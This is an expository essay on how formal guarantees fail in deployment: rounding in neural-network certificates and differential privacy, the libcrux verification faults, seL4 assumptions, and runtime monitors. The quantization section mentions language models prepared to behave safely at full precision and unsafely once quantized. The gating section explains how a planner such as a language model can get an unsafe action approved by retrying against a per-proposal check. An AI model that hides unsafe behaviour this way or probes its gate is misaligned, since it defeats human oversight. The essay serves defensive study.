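Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed, for example 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, because the verifier's error could exceed the difference. They also consider exact solvers, but these would probably be too slow, and their results would hold only for networks that run in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep-learning library that supports exact arithmetic.

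Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem by storing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so additions are exact and their order does not matter as long as no result is too large to store. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, verify networks for integer-only processors by modelling the calculation bit by bit, so the proof covers the approximated calculation that the processor performs. However, engineers must then deploy the fixed-point network, whose answers can differ from those of the original. In 2020, Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks.

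Another option is to verify the floating-point program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general program verifiers on 912 problems. Without added models of the mathematical library, the tool with the most correct answers solved 371 problems but raised 121 false alarms. Another made no mistakes in that setting but solved only 162. A third made the dangerous kind of error, declaring 10 false properties true.

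Murray keeps the exact-arithmetic certificate and adds an allowance for rounding. Let m be the computed lead at the input x. The new test is

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x and E₂ bounds it at every other point in the region. The proof goes from the computed lead at x to the exact one, which costs E₁. It then moves to any other point in the region, where the exact lead can be lower by at most Lε, and returns to the computed lead there, which costs E₂.

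When a computer adds n products in any order, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, leaving aside extremely small numbers, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻¹¹ in half precision. For 784 products, the number of pixels in a digit image, the single-precision factor is about 0.005%. For the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, the half-precision factor is about 350%, so the bound is useless.

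The table gives the percentage of test cases certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in double precision before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the bounds.

| Data set | Exact-arithmetic certificate | With rounding allowance | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
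| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (physics data) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The trade-off for restoring the guarantee is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the radius. The test takes 2 to 8 ms per case on a laptop, or up to 16 ms with the measurements. It rejected all the known false certificates and certified nothing for the tampered networks at the standard radii.

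It also certifies nothing in half precision, where rounding matters most. The theory assumes standard rounding after every operation, so it does not cover chips that merge several operations into one. The proofs are machine-checked, but the Python program that applies them is not, so its correctness has to be assumed.

### Noise with gaps in it

Rounding caused more serious failures in differential privacy. A common method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to a statistic such as a count. The proof requires that any result possible with a person's record also be possible without it, and about as likely.

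*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that floating-point noise does not meet this requirement. The usual formula for generating the noise can produce only some of the numbers that a computer can store. The noisy results that are missing when the true count is 0 differ from those missing when it is 1, so a result that is possible for only one of the two counts reveals which is correct. In tests with several noise levels, a single result revealed the count at least 35% of the time. Adding more noise hardly helped. With ε = 10⁻⁶, which should make the two cases almost indistinguishable, the rate was still almost 40%.

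All four general-purpose privacy systems then available to the public had this flaw. Mironov recovered a database of 18,000 records from one of them with fewer than 1,000 queries. The queries used a total ε of less than 10⁻⁶ by the system's own accounting.

Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, rounds the result after adding the noise. If the noise has scale λ, the program rounds to a multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ, and limits the result to the range from −B to B. For a statistic that one person can change by at most 1, the proved guarantee is

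ε = 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹B/λ,

provided that B is larger than λ and smaller than 2⁴⁶λ. With λ = 10 and B = 1,000,000, ε rises from 0.1 to about 0.1000000002. Rounding to multiples of 16 adds an error of up to 8, which is less than the typical noise. Rounding the noise before adding it would not work, because two statistics that differ by less than the rounding step could then never give the same result.

Library developers often chose their own repairs instead. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) showed that the repairs in three libraries also failed. The developers had tried to improve the noise, but adding it to an input of 1 gives only multiples of 2⁻⁵³, while adding it to an input of 0 can give finer values. With noise of scale 1, about 25% of results revealed the input.

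Haney and colleagues' solution, interval refining, chooses a random interval and keeps narrowing it until every number inside would round to the same floating-point value, which it returns. The result has exactly the distribution of ideal noise followed by rounding, so the original privacy proof applies. Their program produced 30,000 samples a second, which is fast enough for publishing statistics. They warn that the method can't always directly replace existing noise generation when an algorithm uses the noise in an intermediate step.

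Rounding in the statistic can also leave the noise too small. In Mironov's example, a program adds 2³⁰ and a very long list of tiny negative numbers. Increasing the first number by 1 should raise the total by 1, but it raises it by 129, because the program now rounds away all the tiny numbers. Noise chosen to hide a change of 1 is too small to hide this. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* that essentially all privacy libraries added too little noise for this kind of reason. They proposed ways of computing sums that restore the expected limit on how much the total can change, or come close to it.

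Private training has the same weakness as private statistics. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, extended Mironov's result to normally distributed noise, including the noise used to train deep-learning models privately. The ε of DP-SGD can therefore be invalid even when batches are sampled correctly.

### Language models after quantization

Quantization rounds a language model's weights much more coarsely than floating-point arithmetic does. With 4 bits, each weight in a group can take only 16 possible values, and the model needs roughly a quarter of the memory a 16-bit version would. Developers often test a model's safety before quantizing it, even though users run the quantized version.

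The studies of quantization report test results. Nobody had proved that the original models would refuse harmful requests, so quantization had no formal guarantee to void. However, tests of the original model may not predict how the quantized model that people use will behave.

Measurements differ even on whether quantization makes models more or less safe. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reviews audits from 2024 to 2026 and finds that safety improved or worsened depending on the model and the method. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that quantization usually makes models less safe but can also make them more likely to refuse, and that 4-bit versions are sometimes at least as trustworthy as the original. More refusal is not always an improvement, because a model may also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

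General quality scores are a poor substitute for new safety tests. The 2026 review cites evidence that individual answers can change while overall accuracy stays the same, and another paper is titled *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026). *Q-resafe* (2025) measures safety directly, by how often a model complies with harmful instructions before and after quantization. It includes methods that adjust the model with example data ranging from harmless to openly harmful, and proposes a patch to restore safety afterwards.

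It is also hard to tell how much of a measured change is due to quantization. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* notes that safety judgments can change with the random seed or the temperature, and that none of the earlier studies compared quantization with a different disturbance to the weights of the same size. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a drop in safety is specific to quantization or would result from any equally large change.

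The review also cites work showing that someone can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Safety tests of such a model at full precision provide no evidence about how safe the quantized version is.

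## Verified code joined to unverified code

Many neural network verifiers prove theorems that assume exact arithmetic, which deployed networks do not use. Theorems about verified software come closer to what runs because they describe the program itself. But engineers rarely verify a whole program, and users run the verified and unverified parts together. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code trusted without them.

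### How verified software is built

Building verified software takes four steps.

1. Engineers write a specification in a proof language, such as F* or Lean. For encryption, it is usually a mathematical version of a published standard.
2. They write an efficient program and prove that it meets the specification for every permitted input. A checking program examines the proof.
3. A translator connects the proof to the code that runs. Some projects write the program in the proof language and generate C from it. Others write it in an ordinary language such as Rust and translate it into the proof language for checking.
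4. Programmers write the remaining parts by hand, such as code for particular processors and the functions that other programs call.

Four shortcuts can leave gaps in this process:

- **Axioms** are statements that the checker accepts without proof. Engineers need some of them, for example to describe what a processor instruction does.
- **Admitted proofs** are unfinished or skipped. Engineers can tell the checker to accept a statement because its proof is missing or takes too long to run.
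- **Unverified translators** may change the meaning of a program, so that the proof describes different code from the code that runs.
- **Unproved wrappers** are hand-written functions that pass data to and from verified ones. They can mishandle a correct result.

Engineers take these shortcuts mainly to save work. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of the verification company Cryspen, estimates in slides for the OpenSSL Conference that each verified component of a secure web connection takes many PhD student-years.

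### Thirteen faults in two libraries

Cryspen, called CE Labs in later versions of Kobeissi's paper, develops the encryption library libcrux. The library includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. Both are designed to resist quantum computers. Cryspen also maintains hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a public key.

Kobeissi, who works at the auditing firm Symbolic Software, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in these libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in wrappers and other unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs.

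| Location | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code | Wrong substitute for an ARM processor instruction | Wrong keys and signatures on some machines |
| Unverified code | Inconsistent byte order across processor types | Decryption failures in Signal |
| Unverified code | No check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker could make keys predictable |
| Unverified code | Message counter too small | Nonces repeat after 4.3 billion messages |
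| Unverified code | ECDSA signatures not limited to one form | Anyone can derive a second valid signature |
| Unverified code | Ed25519 seed altered before hashing | 251 random bits instead of 256 |
| Unverified code | Decryption error not passed on | One malformed message crashes the program |
| Unverified code | ML-DSA size limit doubled | Accepts signatures that the standard rejects |
| Unverified code | ML-DSA count checked one step late | Accepts signatures that the standard rejects |
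| Specification | Wrong constant in ML-KEM decompression | None on running code |
| Specification | Missing conversion in ML-KEM encryption | None on running code |
| Proof | 12-bit values "proved" to fit in one bit | No known effect on running code |
| Axiom | Multiplication defined as squaring | None on running code |

The byte-order fault in Signal affected real users. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes the ML-KEM code that Cryspen supplied to the messaging app as formally verified for functional correctness. At Signal's request, Cryspen also added a new interface that performs the key exchange in stages. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, the fault affected this interface and caused decryption failures on several operating systems. Byte order matters because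 a program that stores the number 1 as the bytes 00 01 will get 256 back if it reads the low byte first.

The machine-readable conditions in Signal's own code around the interface could not have exposed this fault. A copy of this code in Signal's *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5* (2025) shows that the conditions concern the lengths of keys and messages. At one call into libcrux, the code also makes the checker assume that the call succeeded and that two outputs have the right length.

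The other faults vary in severity. The small message counter breaks the rule that nonces must not repeat, but at 1,000 messages a second under the same key, the counter would take about 50 days to wrap around. Guessing a 251-bit seed is still infeasible. The doubled ML-DSA limit made a required check useless. In the smallest version, the code used a limit of 262,066 instead of 130,994, but the value being checked can never exceed 131,072. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) shows that the program accepted invalid signatures from a dishonest signer. It suggests that the late count check could help someone forge signatures, but does not demonstrate a forgery.

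### Cryspen's reply and the repairs

Bhargavan (2026) writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a library's guarantees cover only its verified modules, so users must still test and review the rest. He cites HACL*, an older verified library whose code Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified C files, for example in code that handles byte order.

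Bhargavan acknowledges two of the libcrux faults, including the ARM one. He introduced that fault himself, in code that his test machines never ran. He also points out that libcrux is still a pre-release library, and writes, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

Both sides have a commercial interest, since Cryspen sells verified software and Symbolic Software sells audits. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of burying the ARM fault. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* sees nothing wrong with Cryspen's behaviour and doubts Kobeissi's good faith. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports that Bhargavan later conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Readers can check the faults in the code, whatever either side's motives.

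Cryspen has fixed most of the faults in running code. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa*, a list of security advisories, records the ARM fix and describes an error in ML-DSA verification that is not among the thirteen. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* covers the altered seed and the crash. Cryspen fixed the two ML-DSA checks in March 2026, but Symbolic Software's update that month lists no fix for the multiplication definition.

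### Errors in the specifications and proofs

Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, took Bhargavan's statement about verified code as an invitation. Its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports the two specification errors and the false proof.

The first error is in rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them. To expand x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then discarding the remainder. Half of 2ᵈ is 2ᵈ⁻¹, but the specification adds 1,664, which is the right constant for compression. With d = 1 and x = 1, the standard and the running code both give 1,665, while the specification gives 2,496. Symbolic Software states that the two results differ for every input, which is slightly overstated, because with d = 11 both are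 0 when x = 0.

The second error is a missing conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial, so the encryption specification adds quantities that do not match. The running code includes the conversion.

The build settings told the checker to accept without proof the module that connects the code to the specification, so the checker never compared the two. The code computes the right function but the specification defines a different one, so a sound checker would have rejected any proof that they match. Trying to finish the proofs would therefore have exposed both mistakes. Symbolic Software is wrong to argue that finished proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong function.

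Admitting proofs also hid the false statement that 12-bit values, which go up to 4,095, fit in one bit. The module containing it was slow to check, and the default settings admit slow modules. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen requires all the code to pass verification before it accepts any change. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that turned on full checking.

Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed this module as verified for correctness, although a comment in the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning the checker skips proofs. The package description, Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), also lists serialization and the high-level algorithms as verified. The checker had not accepted a proof for the modules that the build admitted, so the advertised guarantee had not been established for them.

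The multiplication error is harder to assess. Cryspen needed to describe AVX2, the instructions that Intel-type processors use to handle many numbers at once. Its definition of one multiplication instruction ignores the second input and squares the first. Several axioms state how multiplication should behave, for instance that multiplying by a power of two is the same as shifting the bits left. For 3 × 2, that axiom gives 6 but the definition gives 9.

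Symbolic Software concludes that every proof based on these axioms is unsound. The axioms do contradict the definition, and a checker that used both could prove anything. But Cryspen had hidden the definition from the automatic solver, so the solver used only the axioms. If those axioms correctly describe the processor, a proof that relies on them alone can still be right about the running code. The error shows that nobody had checked the axioms against the definition, but does not show that any particular proof has a false conclusion.

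Kobeissi reported no errors in executable code whose proofs the checker had accepted. In that narrow sense, Bhargavan's claim that the verified code had no bugs holds. But users could not rely on Cryspen's documents to find out which code had been verified.

Kobeissi finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified encryption code, but considers them better managed because Amazon runs its proofs automatically and states their scope. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) list 191 proofs of memory and type safety for the C code in its ML-KEM library. They also list 36 proofs for the assembly code, and show that these cover more than the C proofs because they also establish that the results are correct.

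### What a translator can change

libcrux also depends on hax, the program that translates its Rust code into F*. Hax does this in 35 steps, and no proof shows that they preserve the program's meaning. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, wrote five small programs to demonstrate three kinds of gap:

- The translation can differ from the program. If an 8-bit counter at 255 increases by one, the F* version assumes that the program stops, as it does in test builds. In the version that users normally run, the counter silently returns to 0.
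- The description of an operation can be too weak. Some encryption methods rotate the bits of a number by fixed amounts, but the F* library specifies only that the result is another 32-bit number. The checker cannot tell a rotation by 16 places from one by 15.
- A programmer can insert a false assumption. If it contradicts the code, the checker can prove any later statement.

Three of the five programs, one for each kind of gap, passed full verification. The other two failed because of an unrelated limitation of the solver. Kobeissi designed the programs to contain these gaps, so they show what hax can miss, but not that libcrux has the same errors. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* acknowledges that hax genuinely verifies simple arithmetic and loops with fixed limits. One useful repair would be an option to model arithmetic as released programs perform it.

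### A compression program proved in Lean

The boundary between verified and unverified code is clearer in lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone does not guarantee useful compression, since a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

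*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent running the test would not know that the code was verified. The agent then used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and looks for crashes. About 105.8 million runs found two faults:

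- The Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program, could reserve too little memory. It added 24 bytes to the requested size, and for an enormous request the sum wrapped around to a small number. The program could then write past the end of the reserved memory.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted a size stated in the file. If that size was larger than the available memory, the program crashed. No theorem covered this part.

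The theorems still hold. They describe what the compression functions return if the runtime works properly, and they don't cover the archive reader. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault within days, in version 4.29.1, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026).

Some readers objected that the article's title wrongly suggests a mistake in the proof. They also pointed out that the runtime is separate from the kernel, the small program that checks Lean proofs. They are right about the theorem, and the article itself makes the same distinction. But someone who opens an archive also runs the archive reader and the runtime, so calling the whole program verified would also be misleading.

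*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) showed that a malicious program could make Lean's kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1. A month later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that passed because of a fault in Lean's text-handling code, outside the kernel. That fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it. In both cases someone had to exploit the fault deliberately, so these faults matter most to people who accept proofs from strangers. They give little reason to doubt the lean-zip theorems.

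### A verified program that was insecure

In libcrux and lean-zip, the known errors were in running code that the checked proofs did not cover. A 2025 study of a zero-knowledge protocol, which should keep the prover's secret hidden, found that the proofs themselves did not establish the protocol's security. The protocol's developers modelled it in EasyCrypt, a proof tool for cryptography, and generated the running program from the model. The research institute SRI announced that this left "no room for manual coding mistakes".

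Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers*, found that the program still had two critical vulnerabilities. The soundness proof was wrong, so a dishonest prover could convince an honest verifier of a false statement. The definition of zero knowledge was also inadequate, which allowed the verifier to recover the secret. Generating the code automatically could not help, because a faithful translation reproduces the security flaws in the model.

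Oechsner and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier written proof behind the EasyCrypt version. Whether the gap exposes the secret depends on how the reader interprets the protocol and its security claim. Pereira, a co-author, had worked on the original verified implementation, so the study is partly a self-correction. They recommend that reviewers examine the model and assumptions even when a computer has checked the proof.

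### What verification did prevent

The zlib test found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, including the kinds that have affected C versions of zlib for decades. This is strong evidence that the code is robust, but the theorems are only part of the reason. Lean itself prevents many memory errors, and the unverified archive reader had none in its own code either. The theorems also guarantee that decompression returns the right data, which fuzzing for crashes cannot do.

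The two effects are easier to separate in the C compiler CompCert. In a 2011 study that the zlib article cites, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert on randomly generated programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Both parts belonged to the same project, so the difference is good evidence that the proofs prevented errors.

The evidence for libcrux is weaker. Symbolic Software (2026) tested fifteen encryption libraries for faults it had found in earlier audits. Version 0.0.8 of libcrux passed all 54 ML-KEM tests its interface allowed. Several libraries that the firm does not describe as verified also passed every test that could be run on them, so the result does not show that libcrux passed because of its proofs.

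HACL* has the longest record. Bhargavan reports that its large verified components have remained free of bugs, apart from the two specification errors. He helped develop the library, but its use in Firefox and Linux gave many other people a chance to find mistakes. HACL* contains about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, and only 1,800 lines of unverified C. Reviewers still have to trust the translator, compiler and specifications, but they can read all the unverified C, where users have found most of the bugs.

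## Established ways to record and check a proof's assumptions

Reviewers of HACL* know which code its proofs leave out. Users of other verified systems need a similar record of what a proof assumes, and somebody has to act when an assumption stops being true. Kernel developers, aviation authorities and safety engineers have kept such records for years. Some engineers also add runtime checks of a proof's assumptions.

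### A kernel's public list

The developers of the seL4 kernel publish a list of what its proofs take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these assumptions:

- The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors).
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
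- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, called DMA devices, are absent or behave properly.
- For the confidentiality proof only, the model contains every channel through which information could leak.

The developers say they know the last assumption is false. Their proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

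Anyone who builds a product on seL4 has to act when these assumptions change. They have to verify the driver of any DMA device they add, and if they move to another processor, they have to check the list of verified configurations, because not every proof covers every platform. The seL4 developers also remove assumptions when they can. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors a tool now checks the compiler's output, provided the user builds the kernel with the right settings.

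Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, showed how much the timing assumption mattered. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. After a wrong guess, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache that a program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. Spectre did not contradict any seL4 theorem. NICTA (2013), the research organisation behind the kernel, had already warned in its slides that the proof "doesn't cover timing channels". But the list gives timing and start-up code one entry each, so a reader could not tell that timing would become a problem on most modern processors.

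### Proofs in aircraft certification

Certification authorities generally assess airliner software against the DO-178C standard. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, explains how proofs can replace some tests. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* gives the principle that a formal method must be "at least as good as" the conventional approach.

The seL4 list only states assumptions, but DO-333 also requires applicants to justify them. If a proof assumes that an airspeed reading stays between 0 and 500 knots, the applicant must justify that range, for example by citing the sensor's specification.

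Applicants who prove a property of source code must also show that it holds for the compiled program. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, calls this objective "property preservation". Compilation can make a property false, for example when the compiler reorders additions and changes a rounded result. Applicants can trace the source code to the compiled code piece by piece, or analyse the compiled program directly, as Airbus does to find a program's longest running time. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) covers how to claim credit for proofs about compiled programs.

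The applicant has to renew this evidence after a change to the compiler or its settings, because the evidence describes the old program. DO-333 cannot ensure that the requirements were right, and a justification written before the first flight does not show that an assumption still holds after ten years of service. The supplement is also hard to apply without help. Boeing and Rockwell Collins wrote NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* because NASA expected industry to need further guidance.

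### Assumptions in a diagram

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents a safety case as a diagram. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes GSN's symbols and those of a simpler alternative as ways to explain how evidence supports a claim, but recommends neither. The current definition, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), has six main elements. The right-hand column applies them to the braking car.

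| Element | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The car stops before any stationary obstacle |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Apply the stopping-distance theorem |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The proof file |
| Context | Scope or definitions | Speeds up to 20 m/s |
| Assumption | A statement without support | The controller runs at least every 0.1 s |
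| Justification | The reason for a choice | This theorem allows for reaction time |

An assumption applies to the whole argument below it, so the author has to state the cycle time only once. But the standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and the notation does not let authors attach evidence to one. Engineers can measure the cycle time, so it is better stated as a goal, with timing logs as its solution. A reviewer can then ask for new logs whenever the scheduler changes.

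The diagram is not connected to the scheduler and changes only when its owner revises it. The Working Group recommends critical review during maintenance as well as before approval. It also acknowledges that using GSN does not make an argument true.

### Recording reasons for doubt

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter method that also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can be a gap between the evidence and the claim, or evidence that the claim is false.

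To find the gaps, Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether the evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

[P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)],

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Take the claim that the braking car's controller still runs every 0.1 s. The proof file is in the safety folder whether or not someone has changed the scheduler, so both probabilities are 1 and the measure is 0. A timing log might show no late cycles with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, which gives 0.9. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using actual numbers and recommend asking the question informally. Even then, it would reveal that the old proof file is no evidence about the new schedule.

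Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe what happens to a doubt:

1. Someone attaches it to any part of the case, for example "the scheduler may have changed since the proof".
2. The software that displays the case marks that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The case cannot be complete while the doubt is open.
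3. The developers investigate. If the doubt is justified, they change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept a minor flaw as a residual risk. If it is not, they explain why.
4. The doubt and the answer can stay in the case as a comment for later reviewers.

The developers therefore cannot close the case until they have dealt with every recorded doubt. But somebody must first raise each doubt, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document.

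Counting resolved defeaters (doubts about an assurance case) doesn't show whether the serious ones have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that lists resolved and total defeaters, such as 8|10. A team with that score could add 90 trivial doubts, resolve them all and report 98|100, even if the two still open are serious. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about superficial defeaters that inflate confidence. It proposes recording why reviewers included or dismissed each doubt, and what they assumed, so that they can reassess the doubt if circumstances change.

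### A monitor derived from the proof

All of these records depend on a person noticing a change. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, have a computer check instead whether the real system still fits the model in the proof. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller may drain the tank at up to 1 litre per second or choose any flow f up to

f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

where m is the maximum level, x is the current level and ε is the longest time between decisions. At this rate the tank cannot overflow before the controller runs again.

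To derive the monitor, a theorem prover starts from the question of whether any run of the model could lead from one measurement to the next. It reduces this question to arithmetic and settles what it can in advance. The remaining conditions become the monitor. If x⁺ is the new level, f⁺ is the flow and t⁺ is the time since the last decision, they are

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,

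and neither level may be negative. If every pair of successive measurements passes, each step is a possible run of the model, and so is the whole sequence. The original theorem covers all possible runs, so every measured state is safe. The limit on t⁺ would catch the braking car's slower schedule.

ModelPlex uses three monitors at different points in the control cycle. Suppose a tank holds 10 litres and its controller runs every 2 s. Checking only whether the tank has overflowed would be simpler, but the alarm would come too late.

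1. The sensor measures 9.0 litres.
2. The model monitor compares this with the previous cycle. The level was 8.2 litres and the flow was 0.4 litres per second, so the model predicts 8.2 + 0.4×2 = 9.0 litres. The measurement fits.
3. The controller, which nobody has verified, chooses a flow of 0.8.
4. The controller monitor calculates the limit, (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5, and blocks the command before it reaches the valves. A flow of 0.8 would have brought the tank to 10.6 litres.
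5. The monitor substitutes a fallback action that the engineers have proved safe. Here it drains the tank at 1 litre per second, which leaves 7.0 litres at the next decision.

A flow of 0.5 litres per second would have passed the controller monitor but not the prediction monitor, which accounts for disturbances that the model omits. If up to 0.05 litres per second can enter unexpectedly, a flow of 0.5 could bring the tank to 10.1 litres, so the prediction monitor permits at most 0.45.

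Real measurements never match a prediction exactly, so engineers include limits on sensor error and disturbance in the model to keep the monitor from constantly triggering the fallback. In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, the controller monitor stopped an unsafe command after 4 s. A small unexpected inflow began at 12 s, and the model monitor detected it at 14 s, in time for the fallback to keep the level safe. The controller monitor alone would have missed the inflow because it checks only the commands.

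Mitsch and Platzer also generated controller monitors for models of a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot. Generating each monitor took between 2 and 24 s with their faster method. The monitors use interval arithmetic, so rounding can make them too cautious but not too permissive. The 2016 proof did not cover the translation of the monitor's formula into machine code. WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work, including the VeriPhy system, that produces verified executable controllers and reduces the trusted base.

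### When a monitor cannot protect

A monitor can only switch to the fallback, so it offers no protection if the fallback is unsafe. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² in the proof. The monitor detects this just after the car starts to brake, 35.3 m from the obstacle. Its fallback is to brake, which nobody had proved safe with weak brakes. The car now needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

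For this reason, Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety only if engineers can limit how far the real system departs from the model. Without such a limit, the fallback is a "best-effort" measure. The fallback must also be ready in time. The robot arm's alarm worked, but the arm had no usable fallback because it could not compute its stopping path in time.

A monitor cannot check an assumption about something it does not measure. If the tank's sensor always reads 1 litre too low, the changes between readings still fit the model, so every check passes and the tank can overflow. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the approach to systems with unmeasured quantities, where the monitor has to detect violations from their physical effects. But a constant sensor error may have no visible effect until the tank overflows. Some guarantees involve quantities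 that no sensor can measure, such as the ε of a training run, for which privacy audits estimate only a lower bound.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to any such check. Suppose two situations require different decisions, such as a dry road on which a car may continue and an icy one on which it must brake. Then

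α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the risk of permitting an unsafe action, 1 − β is how often the check permits a useful action when it is safe, and δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations. If the roads look identical, δ is 0. A check that wrongly lets the car continue on ice at most 1% of the time can then let it continue on a dry road at most 1% of the time. Only a better sensor can improve this.

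### Unverified planners behind a gate

Wan and colleagues mainly study gates, programs that approve or reject actions proposed by an unverified planner, such as a language model. Engineers like this design because they hope to retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety case.

The gate is commonly built to test each proposal separately, so a planner that keeps trying after each rejection becomes more likely to get an unsafe proposal approved. If each test independently has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe proposal, the chance of approving at least one is 40% over ten unsafe proposals and 92% over 50. The same effect makes the controller that tests best out of 100 look safer than it is.

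Wan and colleagues calculate the whole set of permitted actions before looking at any proposal, and limit the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. Trying again then gives the planner no advantage. The risk over a whole run is at most the sum of these probabilities for all steps, plus the risk that the safety proof from the design stage does not hold. With a probability of 0.001% per step, 1,000 steps add 1% to this bound.

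The guarantee holds only if the planner cannot bypass the gate and the engineers have certified the fallback. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) likewise rely on a simple, formally verified controller in their work on a related design, the Simplex architecture. The newer methods therefore let engineers change the planner freely but still require a proved fallback.

### The Nimrod and paper safety

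In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the accident was avoidable. His report, quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but it missed the key dangers.

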